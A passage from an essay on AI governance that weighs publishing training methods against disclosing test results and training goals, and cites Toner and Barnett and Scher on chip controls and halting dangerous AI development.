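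Some benefits of openness do not require publishing training methods, however. Toner wants laboratories to disclose test results, the goals they train models to pursue, and their reasons for thinking their precautions are sufficient. She notes that this information overlaps little with trade secrets about how they build models. The public could therefore learn more about the risks even if suppliers published less code. But these disclosures would not help an outside researcher who needs to train a model to test a safety method.

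A short delay can still be valuable, for instance while companies repair software that a new model can break into. But a general restriction on training libraries would burden every user, even though the few weeks gained would only occasionally be useful. A temporary hold on one unreleased method would be easier to defend if the method made a known dangerous capability much cheaper to develop. Someone would have to recognise such a method before its release, though, and suppliers often cannot know which capabilities their customers will use it to develop.

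Even strong supporters of restricting AI have not worked out how to limit the release of training methods. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build the capacity to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. They treat control of specialised chips as a central tool and list what could work besides chips and security as a topic for further research.
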